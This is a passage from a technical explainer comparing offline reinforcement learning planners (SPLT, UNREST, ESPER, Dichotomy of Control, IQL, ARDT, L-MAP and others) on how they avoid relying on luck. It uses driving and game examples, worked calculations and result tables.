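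The reward may have played a part. In the retest, a crash cost 10 and the speed term was

1 − |speed − desired speed| / maximum speed.

A car can earn at most 1 per step from this term, which isn't enough to offset a predicted crash over a five-step horizon. A stationary car earns a positive reward whenever the desired speed is below the maximum. Villaflor and colleagues simply rewarded faster driving, although they also penalised crashes heavily.

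The short horizon can't be the whole explanation, because SPLT also looked only five steps, or half a second, ahead in the 2022 Leaderboard test. But it can turn a brief wait into a permanent one. Beyond the horizon, SPLT relies on an estimate learned from what the recorded drivers did next, and those who had stopped usually drove on. Suppose the table gives waiting a score of 60, nearly all of it from driving on afterwards, while moving now has a worst case of −10. The planner waits, faces the same choice half a second later, and waits again, so it never earns the 60.

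A tester can detect this loop by comparing predicted and actual returns, as with a planner whose plans depend on luck. Here the predicted return stays high while the car doesn't move. If the car still doesn't move when the tester runs the same models with the mean rule, the minimum isn't the cause.

### Caution only where chance matters

UNREST (UNcertainty-awaRE deciSion Transformer) modifies Decision Transformer so that the planner conditions on a high return only when chance is unlikely to affect the outcome much. It doesn't need a model that generates futures.

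To find out where chance matters, Li and colleagues train two transformers to predict the remaining return R_t. One sees only the earlier states and actions, and the other also sees the new state s_t. Their measure of uncertainty is the divergence between the two predictions:

u_t = KL( p(R_t | history, s_t) ‖ p(R_t | history) ).

The average of this quantity over the possible new states is the conditional mutual information between the new state and the return. It is large when the new state changes the forecast of the return a lot.

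For two normal distributions, the divergence is

ln(σ₀/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before seeing the new state, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after. Suppose the forecast in the car problem is 80 ± 10. If the lead car starts to brake and the forecast becomes 55 ± 5, the uncertainty is 3.4. If nothing much happens and it becomes 81 ± 10, the uncertainty is 0.005. UNREST's threshold is 3, and most values in the driving data lie below 0.0001. To represent more complicated forecasts, UNREST combines five networks for each prediction.

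The method then works as follows:

1. Mark every recorded step whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold. An uncertain stretch begins there and ends only after about two seconds without another marked step.
2. In the remaining, certain stretches, replace the usual return-to-go with the rewards up to the next uncertain stretch, and tell the network how many steps that covers.
3. In uncertain stretches, replace the return with a blank symbol, so that the network simply imitates the recorded driver.
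4. While driving, find the five recorded states most similar to the present one and average their uncertainty. If the average is high, feed in the blank symbol. Otherwise, request a fairly high return for the next 100 steps, or ten seconds.

Measuring the return over fewer steps leaves less time for luck to accumulate. Li and colleagues adapt the bound that Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved for return conditioning, replacing the full run length H with the shorter span h. The bound scales with the square of the span, so a request covering 100 steps instead of 1,000 makes it a hundred times smaller, other things being equal.

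In the driving tests, UNREST did 4 to 8 points worse than SPLT on infraction score but more than 40 points better on route completion. In one example, the measured uncertainty rises as the car approaches a red light that might change, then falls after the decision to stop.

UNREST's caution is only as good as that of the driver it imitates, which was a competent autopilot. Cutting off the return at the next surprise is also risky. In the car problem, driving fast and close could earn a follower the most before the lead car brakes, and the shortened return wouldn't include the crash that follows. Imitation would then take over too late. The driving results don't show how often this happens.

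How much of a route a planner completes depends heavily on where it is cautious. In one variant, Li and colleagues replaced the search for similar states with a simple rule that treated a state as uncertain when, for example, a traffic light was near. In the training town, the infraction score rose from 70.2 to 72.6, but route completion fell from 83.8% to 43.8%. The variant covered little more of its routes than SPLT did, even though it takes no minimum over futures.

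Results in the same paper show roughly how much caution lowers scores when there is little risk. SPLT scored six points below Trajectory Transformer on the nearly deterministic D4RL tasks. On three versions with added randomness, SPLT averaged 93.0, ahead of Trajectory Transformer at 89.6 but behind UNREST at 96.0. UNREST also did worse than a less cautious method on the deterministic tasks, averaging 73.0 compared with 74.7 for ordinary Decision Transformer. Li and colleagues explain that dividing up the recordings is unnecessary there and shortens the planner's view.

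### Letting other drivers react

*Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving* (Villaflor, Yang and colleagues, 2024) directly addresses the frozen robot problem. It presents Villaflor's later planner, which gives every vehicle its own mode and averages over eight sampled futures.

The model predicts a movement for each of a vehicle's eight modes, but training corrects only the prediction closest to what happened, which encourages the modes to specialise. When the planner scores a plan, it advances all the vehicles one step at a time, and each one's next move depends on where the others are, including the planner's car.

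The planner's 200 merging episodes covered ten situations, each with 20 random arrangements of the other cars. Villaflor and colleagues counted an episode as static if the car stopped for a long time. The last column below covers the episodes that were neither successful nor static, and these should be mostly crashes.

| Planner | Success | Static | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rule, vehicles react | 96.5% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
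| Mean rule, predicted paths fixed | 78.3% | 20.5% | 1.2% |
| Imitation with the same model | 50.2% | 46.5% | 3.3% |
| Best version of the data-collecting controller | 85.5% | 1.5% | 13.0% |

With fixed paths, the planner's predictions don't include a driver slowing down to let it in, so they show merging as leading to a collision. The extra caution did not visibly improve safety. Other failures were about as common in both versions, and the whole difference in success came from standing still. The comparison slightly overstates the importance of other drivers' reactions, because the fixed version also stops the planner's own car from reacting within a plan.

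Imitation used the same model but stood still in almost half the episodes. It always carried out the most likely mode, and the most common behaviour in the recordings was very cautious. The planner tries all eight modes, so it can find a more assertive one that the recorded drivers used less often.

None of these versions uses the max-min rule, so the experiment doesn't show that SPLT's minimum was the cause. But the planner's reward shows why the rule could matter. A collision subtracts 20, and driving at the speed limit adds about 1 per step. If one of eight futures contains a crash, the penalty lowers a plan's average by 2.5, which a few steps of normal driving can make up. The same future would lower the plan's score by the full 20 under the max-min rule.

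The results also depend on CARLA's simulated drivers, which brake readily when a car pushes in. A planner that relies on this could be too aggressive on a real road.

### Measuring the price of caution

Counting only collisions rewards a planner for standing still, and so do some benchmarks. Villaflor and colleagues found that many leading CARLA systems avoided difficult encounters by driving well below the speed limit. The simulator's pedestrians cross in front of the car at a constant speed, so a slow enough car never hits them. For a later test on long routes, the researchers retrained a leading system on recordings made at the speed limit instead of at a constant 4 metres per second.

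A useful test reports at least three rates: how often the planner succeeds, how often it causes harm and how often it gets stuck. It should report them separately for benign and adverse episodes. These made-up figures show why:

| Planner and situation | Success | Standstill | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, benign | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Cautious, adverse | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Bold, benign | 98% | 2% | 0% |
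| Bold, adverse | 70% | 5% | 25% |

If 10% of episodes are adverse, the cautious planner prevents 25 accidents in 1,000 episodes and causes 287 additional standstills, or about 11 per accident prevented. If half are adverse, the ratio is 2.5 standstills per accident prevented. A single average over all episodes would hide this difference and apply only to the mix of situations in that test.

The tester has to decide which episodes are adverse without looking at how the planner behaved. A car that never enters a junction meets no danger there, so its episode would otherwise look benign. In a simulator, the tester can run every episode twice from the same starting position, once with the hazard and once without. In the car problem, the lead car would brake in one run and speed away in the other.

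A standstill is also better defined by lack of progress along the route than by low speed. *Frozone* (2020), a method for steering robots around crowds that might trap them, describes frozen robots as halting or oscillating indefinitely, and a speed threshold would miss the ones that oscillate. A test could instead count a standstill when the car gains less than five metres in 30 seconds. Waiting at a red light shouldn't count, and a competent reference driver on the same route can show which waits were necessary.

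This still misses a planner that never stops but is always slow. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that complete standstill is only the extreme case, and gives the example of a self-driving car creeping across an intersection. It cites one experiment in which performance fell by a factor of three at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots didn't freeze completely until 0.55. The tester should therefore also report how long the planner takes in benign episodes compared with the reference driver, and harm per kilometre as well as per episode.

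## When another cure for optimism serves better

A planner can avoid relying on good luck without planning for the worst case. UNREST does this by imitating the recorded driver wherever chance affects the outcome. Most other methods rate each plan by its average outcome. In the earlier example with four futures of known probability, a method with correct estimates of those averages picks "follow", while the max-min rule picks "hang back", which has a lower average return. When the extra caution isn't worth that loss, one of the methods below is probably the better choice.

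### Requesting an average instead of a lucky return

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a small gambling game to show what goes wrong when a user requests a return. The data come from a policy that chooses among three actions uniformly at random. Each gamble has two equally likely results.

| Action | Possible returns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| a0 | 5 or −15 | −5 |
| a1 | 1 or −6 | −2.5 |
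| a2 | 1 | 1 |

If the user requests a return of 5, Decision Transformer always takes a0 and averages −5. Requesting 1, the best average available, also fails. A third of the recorded runs that returned 1 did so through a lucky outcome of a1, so the network takes a1 a third of the time and averages −0.17.

Their method, ESPER, replaces the return with a label that doesn't depend on luck. Let I be any label computed from a complete recorded run, and suppose a policy imitates the runs with I = z. Paster and colleagues prove that the policy reliably produces runs with that label if and only if, at every step,

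p(s_t | history) = p(s_t | history, I = z).

Once the earlier states and actions are known, the label must not change the forecast of the next state. The label "took a2" meets this condition, but "returned 1" does not, because the a1 gamble always succeeds in runs with that label.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a perfectly trained network and a policy that remembers the whole run. The first version omitted the memory requirement, and Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. In it, an agent makes two yes-or-no choices in an environment with no randomness. The runs yes-yes and no-no share one label. A policy without memory that imitates those runs picks yes half the time at each choice, so half its runs mix yes and no. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, but they report that policies without memory work well in practice.

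ESPER learns its labels in three stages:

1. An encoder sorts the recorded runs into clusters, while a second network learns to predict the next state with the help of the cluster. The encoder minimises −β_act log p(a_t | s_t, I) + β_adv log p(s_(t+1) | history, a_t, I). It therefore favours clusters that reveal the agent's actions and avoids clusters that help the second network.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
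3. A transformer trains as in Decision Transformer, with these averages in place of the recorded returns.

In the gambling game, the clusters can be the three actions, so a request for 1 produces a2. Paster and colleagues also tested two harder games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it neglects the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half the recordings come from a player that only stacks pieces in that column, relying on the opponent to neglect it. In a simplified 2048, the agent wins by making a 128 tile. The highest possible average is 1 in every game.

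| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER also did no worse than Decision Transformer on nearly deterministic tasks, where there is little luck to remove. It averaged 64.2 across nine D4RL datasets, compared with 62.7. In a deterministic environment, each run can have its own cluster, so the cluster's average return is that run's return.

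An average doesn't show how much the outcomes vary, though. A plan that always returns 5 gets the same label as one that returns 55 or −45 with equal chance. Yang and colleagues add that ESPER ignores randomness in the rewards themselves, and that it may blend two very different behaviours with the same average. The adversarial training is also sensitive to its settings. ESPER suits a designer who cares about average return, wants to request a particular level of performance, and has enough recordings to train a decent model of the environment.

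### Choosing a code with the luck taken out

Dichotomy of Control (Yang et al.) applies a similar condition to a latent code, covering rewards as well as states. At deployment, the program samples many codes from a prior that depends on the starting state, estimates the average return of each, and keeps the best one for the whole run, so the user doesn't have to request a return.

Suppose one action returns 100 1% of the time and 0 otherwise, while another always returns 10. Dichotomy of Control compares their average returns, 1 and 10, and chooses the second action.

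Yang and colleagues also tested Dichotomy of Control on Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example of a good action that the behaviour policy rarely takes, where return conditioning fails whatever return is requested. They varied the good action's share of the recorded choices, p, from 0.1 to 0.5. The good action gave a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p, and the bad one did so with probability p. With 1,000 recorded choices, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average reward at every p tested, while return conditioning was still equally likely to choose either action.

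Under the assumptions of Yang and colleagues' proof, the policy for a code produces each possible run with the same probability as that run has among the recordings with that code. The policy's returns therefore have the same distribution as the returns in those recordings, so a cautious designer could rank codes by CVaR instead of the average, without a world model. Yang and colleagues didn't try this, and the worst 5% of returns would be hard to estimate for a code with few recordings.

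The method can't combine the good first half of one run with the good second half of another, a limitation Yang and colleagues list. It is a good choice when the recordings contain complete runs of good behaviour and the designer has no reliable way to pick a target return.

### Learning values without imagining futures

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) can combine parts of different runs, and it did slightly better than SPLT in the NoCrash driving test. IQL trains two value functions (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*). Q(s, a) estimates the return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) estimates the value of acting well from s.

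Ordinary Q-learning would set V(s) to the highest Q over all actions. Some of those actions never appear in the recordings, and the network may badly overrate them. IQL looks only at recorded actions and replaces the maximum with an expectile, the number m that minimises the average of

|τ − 1(x < m)| × (x − m)²,

where 1(x < m) is 1 if x is below m and 0 otherwise. Values above m get weight τ and values below it get weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the mean, and it approaches the maximum as τ approaches 1.

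A loss that favours high values could easily favour lucky outcomes. In the five-state example, where a1 returns 10 or −10 and a2 returns 6 or 4, the expectile of the returns is 20τ − 10 for a1 and 4 + 2τ for a2. At τ = 0.7, a2 has the higher expectile (5.4 against 4), but at τ = 0.9, a1 does (8 against 5.8).

Kostrikov and colleagues saw this problem and warn that a high target may only reflect a "lucky" sample. They avoid it by using a different loss for each value function:

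- Q learns by ordinary squared error, with r + γV(s′) as its target, so it averages over chance.
- V learns the expectile of Q over the recorded actions, so it leans towards good actions.

In the example, Q is 0 for a1 and 5 for a2. V is 4.5 at τ = 0.9, below the best action's value of 5. The policy then imitates the recorded actions with weights exp(β(Q − V)). With β = 1, a2 gets about 148 times the weight of a1.

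Although the expectile doesn't reward luck in theory, it can in practice if Q fails to average over chance. When states are continuous, nearly every recorded pair of state and action occurs only once, so Q averages over chance only if the network treats similar situations alike. If the network instead memorises the four outcomes in the example, V rises to 7.5 at τ = 0.9, which is more than any policy can average, and a1 gets 98% of the weight. A much larger error for Q on held-out transitions than on training transitions would be a warning sign.

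A moderate τ limits the damage. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as the typical value. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ lowered IQL's total return by 16.2%, although errors in Q unrelated to luck could also explain that drop.

IQL is preferable to max-min planning when average return is the goal, the recordings cover similar situations many times, and the agent has to react quickly. *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports average scores of 84.1 for IQL and 82.2 for Trajectory Transformer on twelve D4RL datasets. IQL's drawback is that it produces no imagined futures for a person to inspect.

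### Putting the worst case into the training labels

All these methods average over what happened in the recordings. That can go wrong against an opponent, because the recorded opponents may have been weaker than the next one. Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, keep the worst case but calculate it during training. Their method, ARDT, needs recordings that include the opponent's actions, written ā here. It replaces each recorded return with

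Q(s_t, a_t) = min over ā_t of [ r_t + max over a_(t+1) of Q(s_(t+1), a_(t+1)) ].

Each new label is the return if the opponent makes its most damaging reply and the agent then continues as well as it can, using only moves that appear in the recordings. ARDT estimates the minimum and the maximum with expectiles at levels close to 0 and 1, then trains a Decision Transformer on the new labels. At deployment, the user requests a high return as before, and the model acts without search.

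Tang, Marques and colleagues tested ARDT in Connect Four, with a mixture of near-random and near-perfect games as training data. These are average results from −1 (always losing) to 1 (always winning):

| Opponent's share of perfect moves | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

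ARDT's lead over ESPER is largest against the 70% opponent, where averages over weaker play are most misleading. The worst-case labels didn't help against a perfect opponent. On nine simulated movement tasks with an adversary pushing the robot, ARDT had the best worst-case return on five, ESPER on three and Decision Transformer on one.

The level α of the lower expectile sets how cautious ARDT is. At α = 0.5, ARDT becomes similar to ESPER. In Connect Four against an opponent that moved at random half the time, the default of 0.01 was too cautious, and a somewhat higher value did better.

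Unlike a minimum over SPLT's codes, an expectile depends on how often each outcome occurs. If the choice among the four futures in the car-following example counts as the opponent's move, following beats hanging back whenever α is above 0.04. At α = 0.01, hanging back wins, but following would win again if the chance of hard braking fell from 5% to below about 1.3%.

ARDT assumes that the two sides' moves fully determine what happens next. If they don't, its upper expectile favours lucky transitions as well as good actions. IQL avoids this mistake with its separate Q. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) shows the effect in a small game. Two of the agent's three actions return 8 for certain. After the third, the opponent's best reply leads to a state worth 5 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 15 with probability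 0.1, for an average of 6. Exact maximisation over the recorded outcomes would value this action at 15, so ARDT chooses it.

Their correction, CART, averages over chance and takes the minimum only over the opponent's replies, much like Wald's criterion. It values the three actions at 6, 8 and 8. CART had the highest worst-case return on average over five small artificial games, which is weak evidence that it would do as well on larger problems.

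Worst-case labels make sense when there is a real opponent whose moves are in the data and the agent has little time to compute. But the degree of caution is harder to change after training. SPLT can replace the minimum with another rule without retraining its models, while ARDT needs new labels and a new policy.

### Searching over averages

With enough time per decision, a planner can average over sampled futures instead of using the worst one. Jiang and colleagues' planner, TAP, compresses each stretch of three steps into one of 512 codes and searches for the sequence of codes with the highest predicted return. It excludes improbable sequences but assumes that the state and the codes determine everything that follows. In a random environment, a code can therefore include a lucky outcome, which the search will select as if the planner could make it happen.

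Luo, Pettet and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction*, correct this in their planner, L-MAP. They hide the return from the encoder when it assigns codes, so that the same actions in the same state don't get different codes just because one run went better. L-MAP then plans as follows:

1. Sample several codes for the next few actions and, for each one, several codes for what might follow.
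2. Decode them into states and returns, and keep the most promising actions.
3. Run a Monte Carlo tree search from there, sampling further outcomes and averaging their returns into the value of each action.
4. Carry out the first single action and plan again.

Step 2 may favour actions with lucky samples, but the averaging in step 3 can correct their values later.

The successor, I-TAP, also uses recent history. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests it on simulated robots pushed by random forces. The agent isn't told how strong the forces are in a given run, but it can work this out from the last 18 steps. This reduces its uncertainty, which may be better than guarding against every possible level of force.

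The table averages their published scores over two robots and three datasets each:

| Method | No noise | Moderate noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-TAP | 89.4 | 82.6 | 74.3 |
| L-MAP | 84.3 | 75.9 | 67.0 |
| TAP | 77.5 | 50.3 | 54.7 |
| CQL | 86.2 | 62.9 | 60.0 |
| IQL | 86.3 | 57.0 | 49.8 |
| Decision Transformer | 61.9 | 54.8 | 45.8 |
| 1R2R, risk-averse | 70.4 | 52.4 | 45.1 |

L-MAP's lead over TAP is 7 points without noise, 26 with moderate noise and 12 with high noise. It is larger with noise, as one would expect if TAP's search relies on luck. The comparison isn't entirely even, because I-TAP, L-MAP and Decision Transformer trained on data from all the noise levels together, while CQL and IQL trained on each dataset separately. The scores are also average returns, so 1R2R gets no credit for avoiding rare disasters. SPLT wasn't in the test, so we don't know how a minimum over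 futures would have done.

These tasks suit averaging because new random forces act at every step, and no short list of fixed futures can cover all their combinations. However, with 32 candidate actions and a horizon of nine codes, I-TAP's search took between 0.09 and 0.35 seconds per decision, depending on how much history it used. The slower setting would be too slow for the NoCrash driving test, where the planner acts every 0.2 seconds.

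### Which method to choose

Several rows of the table below usually apply to the same problem. If those rows list different methods, the choice between caution and averaging should normally depend on the type of harm, and the choice of implementation should depend on the computing time. For example, CVaR at a small fraction is a reasonable compromise when the harm is irreversible and the probabilities are known.

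| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is reversible | Averages: IQL, ESPER, Dichotomy of Control or L-MAP | Good runs can make up for bad ones, so a higher average is worth occasional losses. |
| Harm is irreversible | Max-min, or CVaR at a small fraction, if a safe and useful plan exists | Later gains can't undo the harm, and an average is only as safe as the penalty that the designer chose. |
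| Environment is adversarial | ARDT, or CART if chance also plays a part | An opponent looks for weaknesses, and averages over weaker recorded opponents hide them. |
| Environment is indifferent | Averages | Chance doesn't seek out the worst outcome, so guarding against it in every run lowers the return without need. |
| Probabilities are known | The mean rule or CVaR | Both use the probabilities, so a one-in-a-million future can't decide the choice by itself. |
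| Probabilities are unknown, but the possible dangers are known | Max-min over a checked list of futures | The rule needs no probabilities, but one impossible future on the list can rule out every good plan. |
| Little computing time per decision | IQL, ESPER or Dichotomy of Control, or ARDT against an opponent | Training does most of the work, and the agent needs no search while it acts. |
| Ample computing time per decision | L-MAP or I-TAP for averages, SPLT for worst cases | The planner can examine the present situation in detail, and with SPLT the designer can change the rule without retraining. |
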